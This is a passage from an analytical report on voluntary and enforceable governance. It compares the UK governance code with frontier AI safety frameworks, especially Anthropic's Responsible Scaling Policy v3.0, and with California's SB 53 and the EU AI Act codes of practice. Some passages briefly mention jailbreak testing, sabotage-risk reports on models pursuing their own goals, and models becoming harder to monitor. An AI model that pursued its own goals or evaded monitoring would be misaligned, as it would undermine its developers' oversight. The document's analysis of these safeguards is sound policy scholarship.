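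Arcot, Bruno and Faure-Grimaud (2010), in *Corporate Governance in the UK*, read the annual reports of 245 large non-financial companies from 1998 to 2004. They recorded whether each company followed the code's main provisions and, where it did not, what it said about the departure. About a tenth of the companies complied fully at the start, and more than half did by the end. The way boards were organised therefore changed substantially under a code that companies could lawfully ignore. The study has no comparison group, and investors were also demanding better governance in those years, so the code may not explain all of the change.

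Companies were much better at complying with the provisions than at explaining departures from them. In about 17% of cases, companies that departed from a provision gave no reason, although the listing rules required one. Many others used standard phrases that gave shareholders no information about the company's circumstances. The regulator left shareholders to judge the quality of explanations, and few seem to have challenged poor ones. The subscription documents for the Disinformation Code have the same weakness. Google, for example, dismissed fact-checking in one line.

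Shareholders could easily see whether a company complied, because anyone can check whether one person holds two jobs. It is less clear that compliance was always desirable. In a related paper, *One Size Does Not Fit All, After All*, Arcot and Bruno found that companies that departed from the code and gave a specific, well-founded reason performed better than companies that complied with everything. A binding rule would have forced these better-performing companies to comply, which would probably have raised the compliance rate.

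## Frontier AI safety frameworks before and after their status changed

Developers of the most capable AI models write their own safety policies, whereas companies that follow Britain's governance code work from recommendations that somebody else wrote. A *frontier safety framework* is a company's published policy for assessing and limiting severe risks from those models, such as help with making biological weapons. In February 2026 Anthropic, which had published the first one, removed a promise to pause from its framework and described many of its new aims as goals instead of commitments. Less than two months earlier, California had begun to penalise large developers that break their own frameworks.

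### Promises to governments

The White House commitments of 2023 offer a baseline for compliance with promises that nobody enforces. Wang and colleagues found public evidence, up to the end of 2024, for an average of 53% of what they checked. This figure may overstate or understate what companies did, because the evidence came only from the companies' own documents.

Scores on the security of model weights averaged 17%, or about 8 of the 48 available points. Only Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI earned any. The low average may reflect secrecy as much as weak security. On six of the eight commitments, at least one company scored 100%.

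The commitments also covered less than their headings suggest. The seven companies that signed in July 2023 promised to apply them only to models more powerful overall than any then on the market, so a company that stayed slightly behind GPT-4 could keep releasing models without the commitments applying. When eight more companies signed in September, the White House changed the wording to cover models more powerful than the signatory's own best.

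At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies made a more specific promise, and four others joined later. Each company said it would publish a safety framework by the next summit, in February 2025, and define the level of risk it considered intolerable. It would not develop or deploy a model whose risks it could not keep below that level. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, counted 12 published frameworks in December 2025, all from companies that had signed in Seoul. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by Williams and Freund for the research centre GovAI, gave the same total in early 2026.

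Twelve of the 20 signatories (60%) had therefore published a framework, the part of the promise that is easiest to check, though not all of them did so on time. xAI had only a draft by the deadline and published its final version six months late. The count doesn't measure whether the companies follow their frameworks or how many would have written one anyway. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had all written theirs before or around the time of the summit.

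### How firm the promise to pause was

Anthropic first published its *Responsible Scaling Policy* in September 2023. In version 2.2 (2025), the company called it a "public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without adequate safeguards. The policy matched levels of dangerous capability with sets of safeguards called AI Safety Levels, or ASLs. If a model was about to reach a capability before the matching safeguards were ready, Anthropic was supposed to stop until they were.

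The promise always had an exception. According to Williams and Freund, the 2023 version let Anthropic loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency", such as when a reckless bad actor was about to cause a global catastrophe. Version 2.0, from October 2024, widened the exception considerably. Anthropic might lower its safeguards if another developer passed, or was about to pass, one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent safeguards. If Anthropic did this, it would also put significant effort into persuading the US government to regulate.

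This exception was in a footnote, and many people believed that Anthropic had bound itself to pause regardless of what its competitors did. Williams and Freund fault the company for not correcting them. Like the workers who think an unenforceable noncompete binds them, these readers thought a text was more binding than it was. The mistake benefited Anthropic, which received credit for a firmer promise than it had made.

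### What version 3.0 changed

Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) took effect on 24 February 2026. Anthropic rewrote the policy mainly because it believed the overall danger depends on every developer. If one company pauses while others continue, the developers with the weakest protections set the pace, and the cautious company loses its ability to do safety research. The new version sorts Anthropic's aims by how firmly the company is committed to them.

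| Type of aim | What Anthropic undertakes | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Company plans | To carry them out whatever rivals do | Keep at least its current ASL-3 safeguards against help with chemical and biological weapons |
| Commitments that depend on competitors | To delay a model in two defined situations | Delay a highly capable model if Anthropic has a clear lead and cannot yet argue that the risk is contained |
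| Roadmap goals | To pursue them and grade itself in public | Build an automated search for weaknesses in its safeguards |
| Industry recommendations | To argue for them, without promising to follow them alone | Security good enough to stop a hostile state from stealing model weights |

Anthropic describes the roadmap goals as "not hard commitments", an unusually clear case of a company disclaiming its own promises. It kept some firm procedural duties, including a report on its models' risks every three to six months and a yearly outside check that it has followed the policy's main procedures.

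The second row still includes a promise to delay, which is closer to the old promise than headlines about a dropped pause suggested. How the two promises differ depends on what Anthropic knows about its rivals.

| Situation | Versions 2.0 to 2.2 | Version 3.0 |
|---|---|---|
| A rival is reaching the threshold without equivalent safeguards | Anthropic may lower its safeguards | No promise to delay |
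| Anthropic can't tell what its rivals are doing | Keep the safeguards or pause | No promise to delay |
| All relevant rivals have strong safeguards | Keep the safeguards or pause | Match the rivals, and delay if necessary |
| Anthropic has a significant lead | Keep the safeguards or pause | Delay as needed while the lead lasts |

The two policies diverge in the second row. Anthropic used to need evidence about competitors before it could relax, whereas now it has to wait only if it has such evidence. Anthropic concedes that this evidence will often be missing. The third situation also requires strong evidence about *every* competitor with a highly capable model. If there were five such competitors, and each independently had an 80% chance of showing that its risks were contained, all five would do so only 33% of the time (0.8⁵).

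Version 3.0 is explicitly based on the logic of the stag hunt described earlier. Whether that logic applies is disputed, because some developers may be in a prisoner's dilemma instead.

The stated status of Anthropic's policy changed from a "public commitment" to a "voluntary framework", but its legal status stayed the same because neither version created a legal duty to pause. In May 2026, the subtitle on the policy's web page was still about securing against emerging threats. By 2 December, Anthropic (2026) had replaced it with "A voluntary framework for addressing catastrophic risks from advanced AI systems".

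Anthropic changed the requirements in its safety framework as well as their label, so either could explain any later change in its conduct. For example, it moved the strictest security standard from its own promises to its recommendations for the industry. The label's effect would be easier to isolate if Anthropic had kept the same safeguards and only relabelled them as goals.

### The record under the earlier versions

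In October 2024, Anthropic admitted on its policy's web page to four shortfalls in the policy's first year (Anthropic, 2026). It had finished one round of tests three days late. It had also changed its tests of model autonomy without updating the policy, left out some basic techniques for drawing out a model's full abilities, and failed to design one set of tests to provide the safety margin described in the policy. Anthropic judged that none of this had made its models meaningfully less safe. It responded partly by changing the policy to extend the interval between tests from three months to six.

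Critics were more troubled by changes made to the text just before a requirement applied. Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* reported in May 2025 that Anthropic may have abandoned one of its earliest promises, to define the ASL-4 safeguards before it had a model that needed ASL-3. The company's list of versions did not highlight the change, but a marked-up copy of the policy linked from the same page discussed it. That month Anthropic also narrowed its ASL-3 security standard so that it no longer covered sophisticated insiders, then activated the standard for a new model.

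If a model could do the work of an entry-level Anthropic researcher, version 2.2 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy required the company to explain in writing how it had dealt with the risk that the model might pursue goals of its own. On 10 February 2026, Anthropic determined that Claude Opus 4.6 did not reach this threshold but admitted that this was becoming increasingly difficult to rule out. It published a report on the risk of sabotage anyway. Two weeks later, version 3.0 removed the threshold and left only a much higher one.

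Anthropic had already done much of what the rule would have required, so avoiding that work was probably not its main motive for deleting it, though one could read the deletion as a way to escape a rule that was about to bind the company. The threshold had also become hard to apply, and Anthropic complained that its assessments were more subjective than it would like.

Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, credits the earlier policy with making Anthropic's models harder to *jailbreak*, or trick into giving help that their safeguards should block. Protecting against jailbreaks needed work from many departments with other priorities, and a public commitment that senior managers supported made it easier to get that work done. Karnofsky is defending his own project, but his account fits the timing of the research. The motive he describes, avoiding the embarrassment of missing a public target,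 doesn't depend on legal force.

### Goals met, postponed and retired

*Previous goals* (2026) lists Anthropic's former roadmap goals with their original wording, their target dates and Anthropic's own verdicts. The table covers the goals Anthropic had closed by 19 October 2026.

| Goal | Original target | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Begin one to three ambitious security projects | 1 April 2026 | Two under way by 2 April |
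| Write an internal report on keeping customers' data for safety checks | 1 April 2026 | Finished 29 March |
| List what extreme security would require and cost | 15 May 2026 | Postponed to 30 September, then "broadly achieved" |
| Publish policy proposals for managing AI risks worldwide | 1 July 2026 | Declared complete on 8 July |
| Build a prototype that ties a model's output to specific weights | 30 September 2026 | Finished |
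| Check systematically that Claude's training follows its published principles | 1 October 2026 | Reworded in July, retired in October |
| Find jailbreaks better than outside bounty hunters do | 1 January 2027 | Finished 6 October |

The jailbreak goal has the best evidence because Anthropic had set a test in advance. For each of eight questions about biological weapons and each of three generations of its safeguards, Anthropic compared an automated system with the best human submission. The system won 23 of the 24 comparisons and tied the other. It needed a day or two, while the bounty programmes ran for weeks or months. Anthropic has promised a fuller account, and until that appears outsiders have to trust its scoring.

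The security inventory was four and a half months late. When Anthropic changed the date, it said it had moved people to a broader programme of security improvements. It then built prototype environments but set aside the physical security controls in the original plan.

The retired goal is harder to judge. Anthropic kept its principles for Claude public and used them to assess its models, but it tested those assessments less extensively than it had intended. It also stopped running one of the promised checks on its training data, because the check had found nothing that existing reviews missed. In version 3.0, the company pledged to avoid making goals less ambitious "simply because we are unable to achieve them". It can argue that the check was redundant, but the lighter testing looks more like a shortfall.

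This is a respectable record for goals that came with a disclaimer. It does not show that the disclaimer was harmless, since nobody knows how many goals Anthropic would have met under firmer wording. The record also cannot be compared directly with the one under the older versions. Anthropic chose the roadmap goals to be "ambitious, yet achievable", while it based the old policy's requirements on what would make the risk acceptable, whether or not anyone knew how to meet them. Downs and colleagues would expect a higher success rate when the goals are easier.

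Some of the open goals have flexible terms too. In the latest list, Anthropic (2026) promises that by 15 January 2027 it will provide either a policy proposal on controlling the pace of AI development or an explanation of why it decided against one. This applies "comply or explain" to a single promise, which a company can hardly fail to keep. The largest security goal, due in July 2027, is to complete a "strong majority" of a list of improvements whose details are partly secret.

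Anthropic also revised the policy itself four times between April and July 2026. Not all of the changes loosened it. Version 3.2 let the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which elects most of the company's board, request outside reviews of the risk reports and approve the reviewers. Version 3.3 revised the threshold for novel biological and chemical weapons. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, lists that change and an updated threshold for automating AI research. The current text, version 3.4, dates from 8 July.

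### Arguments over the rewrite

Karnofsky's defence starts with how the old promise affected Anthropic's judgement. Declaring that a model had crossed a high threshold would have forced the company into a very expensive slowdown, so staff felt pressure to find that it had not. Karnofsky does not think this pressure led to unreasonable decisions, but he expected it to grow. A company that has promised only to publish its assessment has less reason to distort it.

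Karnofsky also doubted that a pause would have the effect its supporters hoped for. There may be a long period in which a developer cannot show that its model is safe and nobody can show that it is dangerous. Anthropic activated its ASL-3 safeguards in May 2025 because it could no longer rule out that its models would help novices make weapons. Nine months later, after more research, including a large randomised trial, it still had no compelling evidence that the risk was high. A company that stopped work then might seem to be raising a false alarm, and its competitors would carry on.

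Williams and Freund disliked the rewrite at first but came to view it more favourably. They had never thought Anthropic was likely to pause, so they prefer an honest statement to a promise the company would not keep. They also value the risk reports, which cover some models that Anthropic uses only internally. Their main regret is the loss of reputational pressure. They argue that a report admitting the risks are too high while justifying a model's release won't attract the intense scrutiny that a release in breach of a pause commitment would have.

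In the economic account, the rewrite lowers *r*, the reputational value of complying. Williams and Freund suggest ways to restore some of it with little effort, such as setting a minimum number of safety staff or requiring board approval to release very capable models. They also point out that Anthropic still sets its own goals, grades its own progress and decides what to redact.

The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi) is much more critical in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. He reads the policy as leaving Anthropic with "almost no meaningful commitments at all around decisions about model releases". The policy requires a strong argument for safety in some cases, but Anthropic decides what counts as strong. Mowshowitz sees some sense in separating firm commitments from goals, but he objects that the supposedly firm commitments are not firm either.

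Public criticism grew in the autumn. On 18 November 2026, a statement organised by the Center for AI Safety, a US nonprofit, called Anthropic "not a safe AI company", The Next Web reported. It accused the company of warning against self-improving AI while racing to build it first, and the organisers cited the decision to drop the pause commitment. By their count, more than 1,000 people signed within a week. The reaction suggests that the old promise had helped Anthropic's reputation and that disclaiming it did damage. But the signatories ranged from safety researchers to people who want AI to advance faster, so they probably did not all object to the same thing.

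Twelve days after the statement, Anthropic nevertheless stopped the general release of new advanced models so that its safety and security measures could keep up, according to *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026). Version 3.1 had made explicit that Anthropic remained free to take such steps even when the policy did not require them.

The pause is narrower than the one in the old policy, which covered training as well as release. Anthropic's chief executive still calls stopping or pausing AI development infeasible and undesirable, though he wants to slow it down (Amodei, 2026, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*). But the pause is costly and no law required it, and it came nine months after the company had stopped promising anything of the kind. Anthropic evidently did not need a promise to make at least a limited pause. A single case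 cannot show whether the old promise would have produced an earlier or longer one, particularly since Anthropic was under public attack and preparing to sell shares at the time.

### Whether other companies followed

Many companies had modelled their frameworks on Anthropic's, and Williams and Freund worried that some would use the rewrite as an excuse to weaken their own. That effect would be hard to detect, because Anthropic's two closest competitors had made their promises conditional well before version 3.0. In February 2025 Google wrote that its adoption of its safety protocols might depend on whether others adopted similar ones. Two months later OpenAI reserved the right to adjust its requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI would first have to confirm that the risks had changed, acknowledge the adjustment publicly, and keep its safeguards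 more protective than the rival's.

Both companies wrote these clauses after Anthropic widened its own exception in October 2024. They may have copied Anthropic, or all three may have reacted to the same competition. Anthropic's change of label was larger than theirs, but by 2026 its position on competitors was one they had already stated, though less prominently.

On 29 September 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a one-page pact that President Trump called "morally binding" (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*). The companies agreed to four layers of controls and auditing, including outside evaluators and independent oversight by their boards. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) calls the accord voluntary.

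"Morally binding" is an unusual stated status because it implies an obligation but not a legal one, which is roughly how people in the experiments regarded ordinary promises. The signatories did not agree on what it meant. Amodei told reporters that the accord was only "a start", while David Sacks, the president's AI adviser, treated it as the solution and praised the companies for "accepting responsibility". The text also mentions possible future laws, so companies have a reason to behave well enough to avoid them.

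Two months after the accord, there is nothing yet to measure. Researchers who try to measure its effect will face a selection problem. Anthropic independently volunteered to host outside evaluators with access similar to an employee's and has already begun working with them, so the accord deserves little credit for that. The accord might have more effect on Anthropic's conditional promises. Anthropic has promised that if it has strong evidence that all its competitors with highly capable models have contained the risks, it will do at least as well as they do, and delay its own models until it can. Credible outside evaluators could supply that evidence for the American companies, but Chinese developers did not sign the accord.

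### When state law enforces a company's own policy

California made these frameworks legally binding but let developers write them. SB 53, which took effect on 1 January 2026, applies its strictest rules to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue that train models with very large amounts of computing power. These developers must publish a framework describing how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks, and then comply with it. The state's attorney general can seek a civil penalty of up to $1 million for each violation. New York passed a similar law, the RAISE Act, and the EU's AI Act also requires a safety framework.

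A law such as California's SB 53 changes the legal status of a company's commitment without changing its wording. Before 2026, a company that wrote "we will test each model before release" and then skipped a test had broken its word. Now it has also broken California law if the commitment is in its official framework. The company can still weaken the commitment, but SB 53 requires it to publish any material change within 30 days and give a reason.

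The fines are small for companies of this size. The maximum penalty for one offence is at most 0.2% of the revenue threshold for the strictest rules. In the earlier example, a round of safety testing cost $10 million and was worth $7 million to the developer in accidents prevented and reputation. If skipping the tests always led to a $1 million fine, testing would be worth $8 million, still less than its cost, so the developer would skip it. The law is more likely to work through reputation, because journalists can now report an offence, and through in-house lawyers who do not want to approve one.

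The first prominent accusation came in February 2026, when the Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had broken SB 53 by releasing the coding model GPT-5.3-Codex, Fortune reported. OpenAI had classified the model as high-risk for cybersecurity. The group argued that OpenAI's framework therefore required extra safeguards to prevent the model from acting against its developers' intentions, and that OpenAI had not added them. OpenAI replied that the framework required those safeguards only for models that could also work autonomously for long periods, and said it believed this one could not. It conceded that the framework's wording was ambiguous but said it was confident that it had complied. The attorney general's office would neither confirm nor deny an investigation.

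If the policy had been purely voluntary, this dispute would have been about whether OpenAI had kept its word, but under SB 53 the same ambiguity became a legal defence. Such a dispute gives other companies a reason to write precisely, which would help outsiders, but also a reason to write vaguely or promise little.

Anthropic avoided the problem by keeping two documents. Its Frontier Compliance Framework, published shortly before SB 53 took effect, is meant to satisfy the law, while its Responsible Scaling Policy remains voluntary. In a footnote to version 3.0 of the policy, Anthropic explains that it uses "catastrophic risk" in its plain meaning, whereas SB 53 defines the term with thresholds, such as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries from a single incident. Anthropic also wanted to keep the voluntary policy short and focused on the measures it considers most important.

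These reasons are sensible, but the arrangement also has a legal advantage. Anthropic can set an ambitious goal in the voluntary policy, miss it and revise it without breaking the duty to follow its official framework. The voluntary policy still carries some legal risk, because SB 53 also forbids materially false or misleading statements about how a developer manages catastrophic risk. If Anthropic knowingly made a false claim that it had met a roadmap goal, a disclaimer on the goal would be a poor defence.

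The evidence that enforcement made Anthropic narrow its promises is weak. Anthropic dropped the pause commitment eight weeks after SB 53 took effect, but Karnofsky had been pushing for the change for about a year, since before California passed the law, and the reasons Anthropic gave concern its competitors. By February 2026, Anthropic had also already moved its legal obligations into the other document, so keeping the pause commitment in the voluntary policy would have added little legal risk.

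The enforceable document had to be broader than the voluntary one in one respect. Williams and Freund note that version 3.0 no longer lists nuclear and radiological weapons or cyber operations among its risks. California's definition of catastrophic risk includes nuclear and radiological weapons and some cyberattacks, so Anthropic has to address them in its compliance framework even if its voluntary one omits them. However, SB 53 does not require a developer to pause, and a company can comply by doing far less than the old policy promised.

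New York offers clearer evidence that promises shrink when they become enforceable, although the evidence comes from changes to a bill rather than to the promises themselves. The bill that the legislature passed in June 2025 would have forbidden developers to release a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, with fines of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. Technology companies lobbied against it, and Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 only after legislators had agreed to replace most of it with rules modelled on California's. The agreement removed the prohibition, cut the maximum fines to $1 million and $3 million, and gave developers until 1 January 2027 to comply.

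## How the EU's AI codes of practice work and who follows them

California and New York let each large developer write its own safety policy and penalise developers that break theirs. The EU's AI Act instead sets general duties for every provider and leaves the details to a code that outside experts wrote. Providers that don't sign the code must still meet the duties.

This arrangement came out of a dispute in late 2023, when the Act was nearly finished. France, Germany and Italy opposed untested legal rules for large AI models and proposed "mandatory self-regulation" through codes of conduct instead. The final Act imposes legal duties and lets companies use codes of practice to show that they meet them.

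### The duties behind the GPAI Code

A general-purpose model can perform many tasks and serve as the basis for many products. Article 53 of the Act requires companies that offer such models in the EU to document them, inform the businesses that build on them, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content. Some open-source models are exempt from some of these requirements. Article 55 adds duties for the few providers whose models are advanced enough to pose "systemic risk", such as large cyberattacks or a loss of human control. These providers must evaluate their models, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and keep the models secure.

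Article 55 requires companies to assess and reduce risks but leaves a great deal open, and the GPAI Code fills in the details. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) explains the Code's commitment on who inside a company is responsible for systemic risk. This commitment adds requirements that Article 55 doesn't mention. The company has to name people to oversee the risks, own them, support and monitor the work, and provide assurance that it is being done properly. It must also give them enough staff, money and computing power, and promote a healthy risk culture.

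Thirteen independent experts wrote the code between September 2024 and July 2025. They took comments from AI companies, academics and civil society groups, and nearly 1,000 people attended the opening meeting. Model providers also attended separate workshops with the experts, but nobody voted on the text. In the experiments described earlier, people followed rules more readily if they had helped to make them. The workshops may likewise have made some companies more willing to follow the code, although the experts could adopt rules the companies disliked.

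The summary of training content is an exception. The Commission wrote the template for it outside the code, so every provider has to use that template.

### What a signature changes

Under Article 53 of the EU AI Act, providers may rely on a code of practice to demonstrate compliance until a harmonised standard is published. Providers that follow neither must show "alternative adequate means of compliance" for the Commission to assess.

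According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, the Commission will focus on whether signatories follow the code. Other providers have to report their own measures and explain why these are sufficient, for instance with a gap analysis comparing them with those in the code. A company that refuses the code may therefore still have to measure itself against it. It may also receive more requests for information and for access to its models, because the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these companies, will know less about how the company works.

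Following the code has a weaker legal effect than the *presumption of conformity*, though people often confuse the two. The presumption comes from following a harmonised standard, which is a technical standard that a European standards body writes at the Commission's request. If a provider follows one, the law presumes that it meets the duties the standard covers. Suppose the AI Office suspects that a provider's tests for hacking ability were too weak. If the provider had used the tests in a harmonised standard, the AI Office would first have to overcome that presumption. If it had used the tests in the code, this would count as evidence in its favour, but the AI Office could still conclude that the tests fell short of Article 55.

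| | Signs the GPAI Code | Refuses the code | Follows a harmonised standard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do Articles 53 and 55 apply? | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| How the provider shows compliance | By following the code | By other means, which it must explain | By following the standard |
| Legal weight | Evidence for the Commission to assess | Evidence for the Commission to assess | Presumption of conformity |
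| Available now? | Yes | Yes | No |

Signing a code can also affect fines. Under the European Commission's *Article 101*, the maximum fine is €15 million or, for a provider with worldwide annual turnover above €500 million, 3% of that turnover. When the Commission sets a fine, it must take into account the commitments the company made in a code of practice. In *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released*, Bertuzzi (2025) reported that signatories could expect smaller fines and less scrutiny. This is likely for a company that mostly kept its commitments. But Article 101 does not say that commitments always reduce a fine, and a company that signed the code and ignored it might not get much credit.

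These fines are much larger than California's. A company with a turnover of €20 billion could be fined up to €600 million. In the earlier example, a round of safety testing cost the developer 3 million more than it was worth. If skipping the testing carried a 0.5% chance of a €600 million fine, the developer would break even by testing.

### A route to a compulsory code that the EU has closed

Until July 2026, the European Commission could endorse a code in two ways. It could assess the code as adequate together with the AI Board, which represents the member states. It could also approve the code through an *implementing act*, a binding decision that sets out how to apply a law. The Commission said an implementing act would give a code "general validity within the EU".

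It was unclear what general validity meant. On one reading, the code would have become the only way to show compliance, even for companies that had refused to sign it, which would have made a formally voluntary code nearly compulsory in practice. The Commission and the Board assessed the GPAI Code as adequate on 1 August 2025 instead of giving it general validity.

The European Parliament and Council of the European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) abolished the second route. This amending law entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to the law firm COBALT (2026). Its preamble says that codes of practice do not need formal approval because they have limited legal effect and "do not grant a presumption of conformity". It also confirms that providers can rely on a code that the Commission has assessed as adequate. This had been unclear because the original Act referred to an "approved"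 code without making clear which procedure counted as approval.

Under Article 56, the Commission may also impose common rules by implementing act if the AI Office finds a code inadequate. This gave companies a reason to help produce an acceptable code, since imposed rules might have been stricter. This power puts much less pressure on any single company to sign, because one refusal does not make a code inadequate.

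The change makes the GPAI Code's stated status more reliable, because the code can now become compulsory only if the EU changes the law again or replaces it with common rules. The legal consequences of the Disinformation Code, by contrast, grew after its signatories had joined.

### Who signed and who refused

The first list of signatories had 26 companies, including Amazon, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Mistral, according to Euronews' *Some 26 tech companies sign up to EU Commission's AI Code* (2025). A later European Commission list had 28 full signatories, and the current one has 21.

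| Chapter | Who needs it | Signatories |
|---|---|---|
| Transparency | All providers of general-purpose models | 21 |
| Copyright | All providers of general-purpose models | 21 |
| Safety and Security | Providers of models with systemic risk | The same 21, plus xAI |

Most of the 21 signatories to the safety chapter probably have no model with systemic risk and so no duties under Article 55, which makes the total less impressive. The number fell from 28 because eight little-known organisations, such as Lawise and Cyber Institute, left the list and one joined. No leading developer left, so the fall is less serious than it looks. The Commission's list does not include reasons for the changes, but some of the eight may never have developed a general-purpose model, since companies that only might do so in future could also sign.

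Meta refused to sign the code in July 2025. Joel Kaplan, its head of global affairs, said the code created legal uncertainty for developers and went far beyond the AI Act. xAI said it supported AI safety but considered other parts of the Act and the code harmful to innovation, and called the copyright chapter an overreach. Google signed all three chapters even though it warned that the Act and the code could slow down AI in Europe.

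Kaplan's complaint has some basis. For instance, the commitment to promote a healthy risk culture is hard to find in the wording of Article 55. The code's defenders can answer that a company with a poor risk culture is unlikely to assess its risks well, so the commitment only spells out what the duty involves. Whichever side is right, Meta does not have to adopt the commitment, but it may have to explain to the AI Office why its own arrangements work without it.

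Bertuzzi reports that the US government accused the Commission of forcing American companies to sign the code. Critics later made a similar accusation against the White House's own voluntary framework. The charge is weaker in the European case, because Meta openly refused to sign and kept its access to the EU market. Meta faces more paperwork for refusing, but its legal duties are the same as they would have been without the code.

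DeepSeek and Alibaba, two of China's leading developers, are not on the list either. The Act's duties still apply to them if they offer their models in the EU.

### A second code with a much wider audience

In 2026 the Commission endorsed another voluntary code, on the transparency of AI-generated content. It is based on Article 50 of the Act, which has applied since 2 August 2026. The article requires companies that provide generative AI systems to add machine-readable marks to the systems' output. Organisations that use such systems must label deepfakes and some AI-written text on matters of public interest.

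By the end of July, around 190 organisations had signed the code, according to CADE's *EU transparency code for AI-generated content signed by 190 signatories* (2026). About half were small or recently founded. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic signed the section for providers, while the airline Lufthansa, the jeweller Bulgari and the energy company Iberdrola signed the section for users.

This code has nearly nine times as many signatories as the GPAI Code, but far more organisations are certainly eligible to sign it, so the counts alone don't show how popular each code is. Few companies can train a general-purpose model, while any business might publish an AI-generated video. Nobody knows how many organisations are eligible for either code. If 40 companies could sign the GPAI Code, its 22 full and partial signatories would be 55% of them. If 100,000 organisations could sign the newer code, its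 190 signatories would be 0.2%.

Meta's behaviour is more informative than the totals, because it refused the GPAI Code but signed the newer code as a provider. Both codes are voluntary, rest on binding duties and have the Commission's endorsement, so their voluntary status cannot explain why Meta treated them differently. The difference is probably due to their content, since Meta was already labelling AI-generated images on its platforms and the newer code asked for a smaller change. Approaching enforcement may also have encouraged Meta to sign the newer code in 2026, but it did not lead Meta to sign the GPAI Code.

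It is too early to measure compliance with the newer code. The law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026) notes that providers had until 2 December 2026 to add machine-readable marks to the output of systems on the market before August. National authorities also share enforcement of Article 50, and many were slow to organise. In *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*, 高 (2026) reported for the Chinese business outlet Yicai that by March 2026, seven months after the deadline, only eight member states had told the Commission which office would be their point of contact.

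### What is known about compliance

Signatories with the most advanced models promise to write a safety framework and, before releasing a model, a report on its risks. They send both to the AI Office. They need to publish only summaries, and only if publication is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk. The regulator may therefore know a good deal about compliance that outsiders don't, and outsiders cannot easily score these companies as Wang and colleagues scored the signatories of the White House commitments.

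Companies' published frameworks are weak evidence of the code's effect, because several developers wrote theirs before the code existed and American state laws now also require them. Daws (2026) reports in *OpenAI aligns safety practices with EU AI Act's GPAI Code* that OpenAI explained in July 2026 how its safety, security and transparency work fits the code. This was just before the Commission could begin to impose fines, which suggests that enforcement mattered to OpenAI, although a company's account of its own compliance does not establish that it complied.

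Signatories also belong to a Signatory Taskforce, chaired by the AI Office, which tries to ensure that companies apply the code consistently. This could help with honest misunderstandings, such as the disagreement over the wording of OpenAI's framework in California. The taskforce also gives signatories regular contact with their regulator. Parrillo's interviewees described how much American firms value a regulator's goodwill, even when its guidance is not binding.

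On 2 August 2026 the AI Office gained the power to demand documents, examine models, order changes and impose fines. In serious cases it can ask a provider to withdraw a model from the market. Providers have until August 2027 to bring models released before August 2025 into compliance. Wilson Sonsini reports that the AI Office prefers to begin with "technical compliance dialogues" and uses its formal powers only if these fail to resolve its concerns.

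The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* reports that providers of models with systemic risk received extra questions about Article 55. Mätzler's firm represents AI providers in Europe and had found supervision very cooperative during the first year. The requests indicated that the AI Office now expected companies to have either signed the code or complied with its three chapters in some other way.

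The Commission sent further questions to OpenAI and Anthropic in November, after several safety incidents. It asked how many incidents had occurred, where they had affected the EU and what the companies had changed in response, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026). It also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor.

Both companies had signed the whole code, which shows that signing does not protect a company from questions after something goes wrong. The incidents prompted these questions, and the AI Office may have sent Meta or a Chinese developer requests that never became public, so the two cases do not show that signatories receive more scrutiny than other companies.

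No published study appears to compare how signatories and non-signatories behave. Such a study would have a severe selection problem, because only a few large developers have refused to sign and they differ from the signatories in many other ways. Meta, for example, has released the weights of many of its models, which creates different risks.

A researcher could compare signatories with non-signatories on the summaries of training content, which every provider must publish on the same template. If signatories published these summaries more often or more completely, they would probably be the more compliant companies to begin with, because the code does not cover this duty. The researcher could then subtract that difference from any gap on duties that the code does cover. This correction would be rough, because a company might be careful about copyright and careless about safety, or the reverse.

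### What "voluntary" means when the duty is binding

The GPAI Code is voluntary in that companies may choose how to prove compliance, but they must still assess risks. A company that refuses the code can be fined for neglecting the basic duties in Articles 53 and 55, so calling the code voluntary should have little effect on whether companies carry out those duties.

The cost of refusing can affect a company's decision to sign. Suppose signing would commit a company to €4 million of work that it could otherwise avoid. If it refuses, it has to spend €1 million on a gap analysis and €2 million on answering extra questions, and its expected fines rise by €2 million because the AI Office might reject its alternative. Refusing costs €5 million in total, so the company signs. A company would refuse if it objected strongly enough to the code or if the code's measures were expensive enough.

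The non-binding label also matters where the code is more specific than the law. A signatory that never names anyone to oversee systemic risk has broken a commitment, but it could still argue that it met Article 55 in another way, an argument that would fail if the code were binding. Signatories can also withdraw at any time, and the AI Office has to invite them to sign again when the text changes. A company that withdraws still has all its legal duties but loses the simpler way of showing it meets them, so the freedom to leave is worth less than it would be under a purely voluntary code.

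The Commission does not always treat the code as optional. The study it published on responsibility for risk repeatedly says that providers are "required" to carry out the code's measures. It interprets those measures as lawyers interpret statutes, by looking at the ordinary meaning of the words, the surrounding law and the purpose of the rule. This is reasonable for companies that have signed the code, but someone who read only the study could easily think that the measures also bind companies that have not.

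### Whether staff matter more than status

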